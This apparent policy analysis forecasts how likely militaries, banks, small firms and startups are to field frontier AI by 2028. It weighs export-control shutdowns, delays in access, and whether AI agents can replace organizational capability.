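Customers could hardly have predicted this from the published rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, but the June order treated it as one. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

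The harm was probably small. A week into the shutdown, AI Frontiers argued that OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 was still available and that most work does not need the very best model, and it correctly predicted that access would return. Even if the ban on Fable had been permanent, foreign users would have had a near equivalent 45 days after the order, when Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. But 19 days without access is a long time for a military in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, even though it had chosen to make the change.

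Delays may be more common than shutdowns. The European Union got access to Mythos about two months after the first American organizations. OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to organizations the US government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). In August the administration reportedly finished a framework for such releases but did not publish it, so foreign buyers still cannot tell when they will have to wait (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*).

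Fortune (2026) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to reduce the risk by pooling computing with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore. AI Frontiers suggests that Europe host the data centers that American developers need. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) agrees that hosting could give Europe leverage but warns that it would not stop anyone from switching off an American service.

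### Scores for six kinds of organization

The scores below are our own judgment of how likely a typical organization of each kind is to field AI by the end of 2028. An organization counts if, in at least one core task, it regularly uses a model no more than six months behind the best public one. "Very unlikely" means less than 5 percent, "unlikely" 5 to 35, "toss-up" 35 to 65, "likely" 65 to 90 and "very likely" more than 90.

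| Organization | Train a model | Run an open-weight model | Buy access | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superpower military | Unlikely | Likely | Very likely | Getting units to change how they fight |
| Middle-power military | Very unlikely | Toss-up | Toss-up | The same, plus reliance on a foreign government |
| Small state's government | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Too few engineers |
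| Large bank | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Old processes and computer systems |
| Small firm | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Toss-up | Nobody with time to redesign the work |
| AI-native startup | Very unlikely | Toss-up | Very likely | Reliance on a supplier that may also be a competitor |

A superpower's military could afford to train a model but has little reason to when companies will do it. An AI-native startup, one that organizes its work around AI from the beginning, rarely has the money. DeepSeek shows that a young company can succeed, but it is far from typical. The small firm scores higher for buying than current surveys suggest because prices are falling quickly and ordinary office software increasingly includes AI.

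Harmful uses need much less organization than the table implies. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. A small criminal group could do this without reorganizing.

### A middle-power military

A rich country with a mid-sized military, such as Canada or Australia, has a motive to adopt AI because, as Horowitz points out, countries with small populations and high wages struggle to recruit soldiers.

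Its chance of training a frontier model alone is about 1 percent, since even Meta's spending has not been enough to catch up. Several countries could pool their money, as European governments did for the Eurofighter jet, but that aircraft took well over a decade to develop. The chance of a joint model by the end of 2028 is perhaps 3 percent.

Running an open-weight model and buying access each require three steps, and each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

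| Step | Run an open-weight model | Buy access |
|---|---|---|
| An acceptable model is available | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| The military installs it or signs a contract | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Units regularly use it in a core task | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.42 | 0.54 |

The first number for open-weight models is below 0.90 because the military may rule out Chinese ones, and Amazon's Ergo, an American alternative, is already six months behind. The last step gets 0.70 because a single core task, such as sorting intelligence, is a modest goal. The US military reached it with Maven despite the obstacles Steckler describes.

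The military can try both, but the chances do not simply add up, because both depend on the same units changing how they work. If the availability of the two kinds of model is independent, the chance of having at least one in place is:

1 − (1 − 0.80 × 0.75) × (1 − 0.90 × 0.85) ≈ 0.906

0.906 × 0.70 ≈ 0.63

A second source therefore raises the military's chance of fielding AI from 54 to 63 percent. The organization itself is the biggest remaining obstacle.

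A second source is worth more as insurance. The June shutdown is the only one of its kind in the 45 months since GPT-4 came out. At that rate, the chance of another by the end of 2028, 25 months away, is roughly 40 percent. The next one might hit a different supplier, or Washington might exempt its allies, but the government has also become more willing to intervene. A fair guess is a 25 percent chance that this military loses its main model for at least a week.

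### A large bank

A large bank could pay for a final training run, but it has no good reason to when it can rent a better model. The probability that it trains its own frontier model is under 1 percent.

It can almost certainly buy access, so the question is whether it uses the model in a core task such as checking loan applications. Regulators and liability will slow this down, but the work consists largely of reading documents and applying rules, which language models do well. With a 98 percent chance of access and an 80 percent chance of regular use:

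0.98 × 0.80 ≈ 0.78

Running an open-weight model is less likely. The probability is perhaps 0.65 that the bank accepts an available model, 0.60 that it then installs it, and 0.80 that it then uses it regularly, which multiply to 0.31. The license for Kimi K3 should not be a problem. According to Thunder Compute, its main commercial conditions apply to companies that sell access to the model and to products with more than 100 million monthly users. The bank would run its own model mainly to keep working through a shutdown, and a contract with a second supplier is a simpler way to do that.

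The forecast is much lower if fielding means rebuilding the bank around AI. Only 3.8 percent of the large American financial companies that Yu and colleagues studied had reached that stage in 2025. The share among technology companies grew almost fourfold in three years, and the same growth in finance would give about 15 percent in 2028. Better and cheaper AI agents justify raising this to 20 percent. By the end of 2028, a typical large bank will probably use frontier AI for something important but still have much the same departments.

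### Whether AI agents can replace organizational capital

All of these estimates assume that an organization's ability to change has to come from within, but AI agents may soon provide it. An army that lacks programmers could use agents to write its software, and a bank could use them to connect a model to computer systems that nobody on its staff fully understands. The organizations that Horowitz's theory predicts will fall behind could then catch up quickly.

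Two projects from 2026 show how much work a few people can now do with AI. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs with about 535,000 lines of code, to Rust. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) from the newsletter Engineer's Codex. One engineer, with a team in support, did most of the work and estimated that it would once have taken a team a year or two. The AI cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line.

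These projects show that agents can replace much skilled labor, including some of the coordination a large team needs. But both projects began with a working program that defined what the new one had to do, so the engineers could check the agents' work against it. The engineers also had the authority to make the change. An army that wants AI to help plan battles has no finished example to copy, and several branches may claim the right to decide. Agents could have installed the US Navy's radios faster, but the admirals would still have objected to radio's effect on their authority.

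Agents also can't help an organization change until it gives them access to its systems, and in many places people are resisting that access. The Pentagon official who gets more done with Claude at home could not even connect the military's chatbot to an inbox.

If agents made it much easier for the middle-power military to install and maintain an open-weight model, raising the estimate for that step from 0.75 to 0.95, its overall chance of fielding AI would rise only from 63 to 66 percent. If agents also helped units change how they work, raising the estimate for the last step from 0.70 to 0.85, the overall chance would reach 80 percent. The two software projects provide strong evidence for the first improvement but little for the second.

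The objection is strongest for startups. A new company has no old routines to defend, so it can organize itself around agents from its first day. In a competitive market, AI can therefore spread as startups replace old organizations, without the old organizations having to reform. A country cannot let a startup replace its army, but it can create new units or buy from new companies, as the United States did with the LUCAS drone.

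### What would change the forecast

The clearest evidence for the objection would be an old, large organization that used agents to redesign a department, with records of who made which decisions before and after. Several such cases among banks or ministries would justify raising the estimate for the middle-power military's last step to at least 0.85, but another rewritten program, however large, would not.

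Models could also become less available. If open-weight models fell much more than six months behind the frontier, or the main developers stopped publishing weights, the chance of an acceptable open-weight model could fall from 0.80 to 0.30. That would lower the middle-power military's overall chance from 63 to 57 percent. A second American order that cut off allied militaries could lower the chance of acceptable paid access from 0.90 to 0.60 and the overall chance from 63 to 56 percent. If both happened, the overall chance would fall to 43 percent.

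American law may settle some of this. A customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the June order, and Congress is considering a bill that would clearly give the Commerce Department power over remote access. A ruling against the government would make another sudden shutdown less likely, at least until Congress passed the bill. Published rules on who can use which models, and when, would help foreign buyers plan, even if the rules were strict.

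For training, the most important sign would be a frontier model from outside the United States and China. If a group of middle powers secured tens of billions of dollars and a large supply of chips in 2027, the chance of a joint frontier model by the end of 2028 would still be low, but closer to 15 percent than 3.
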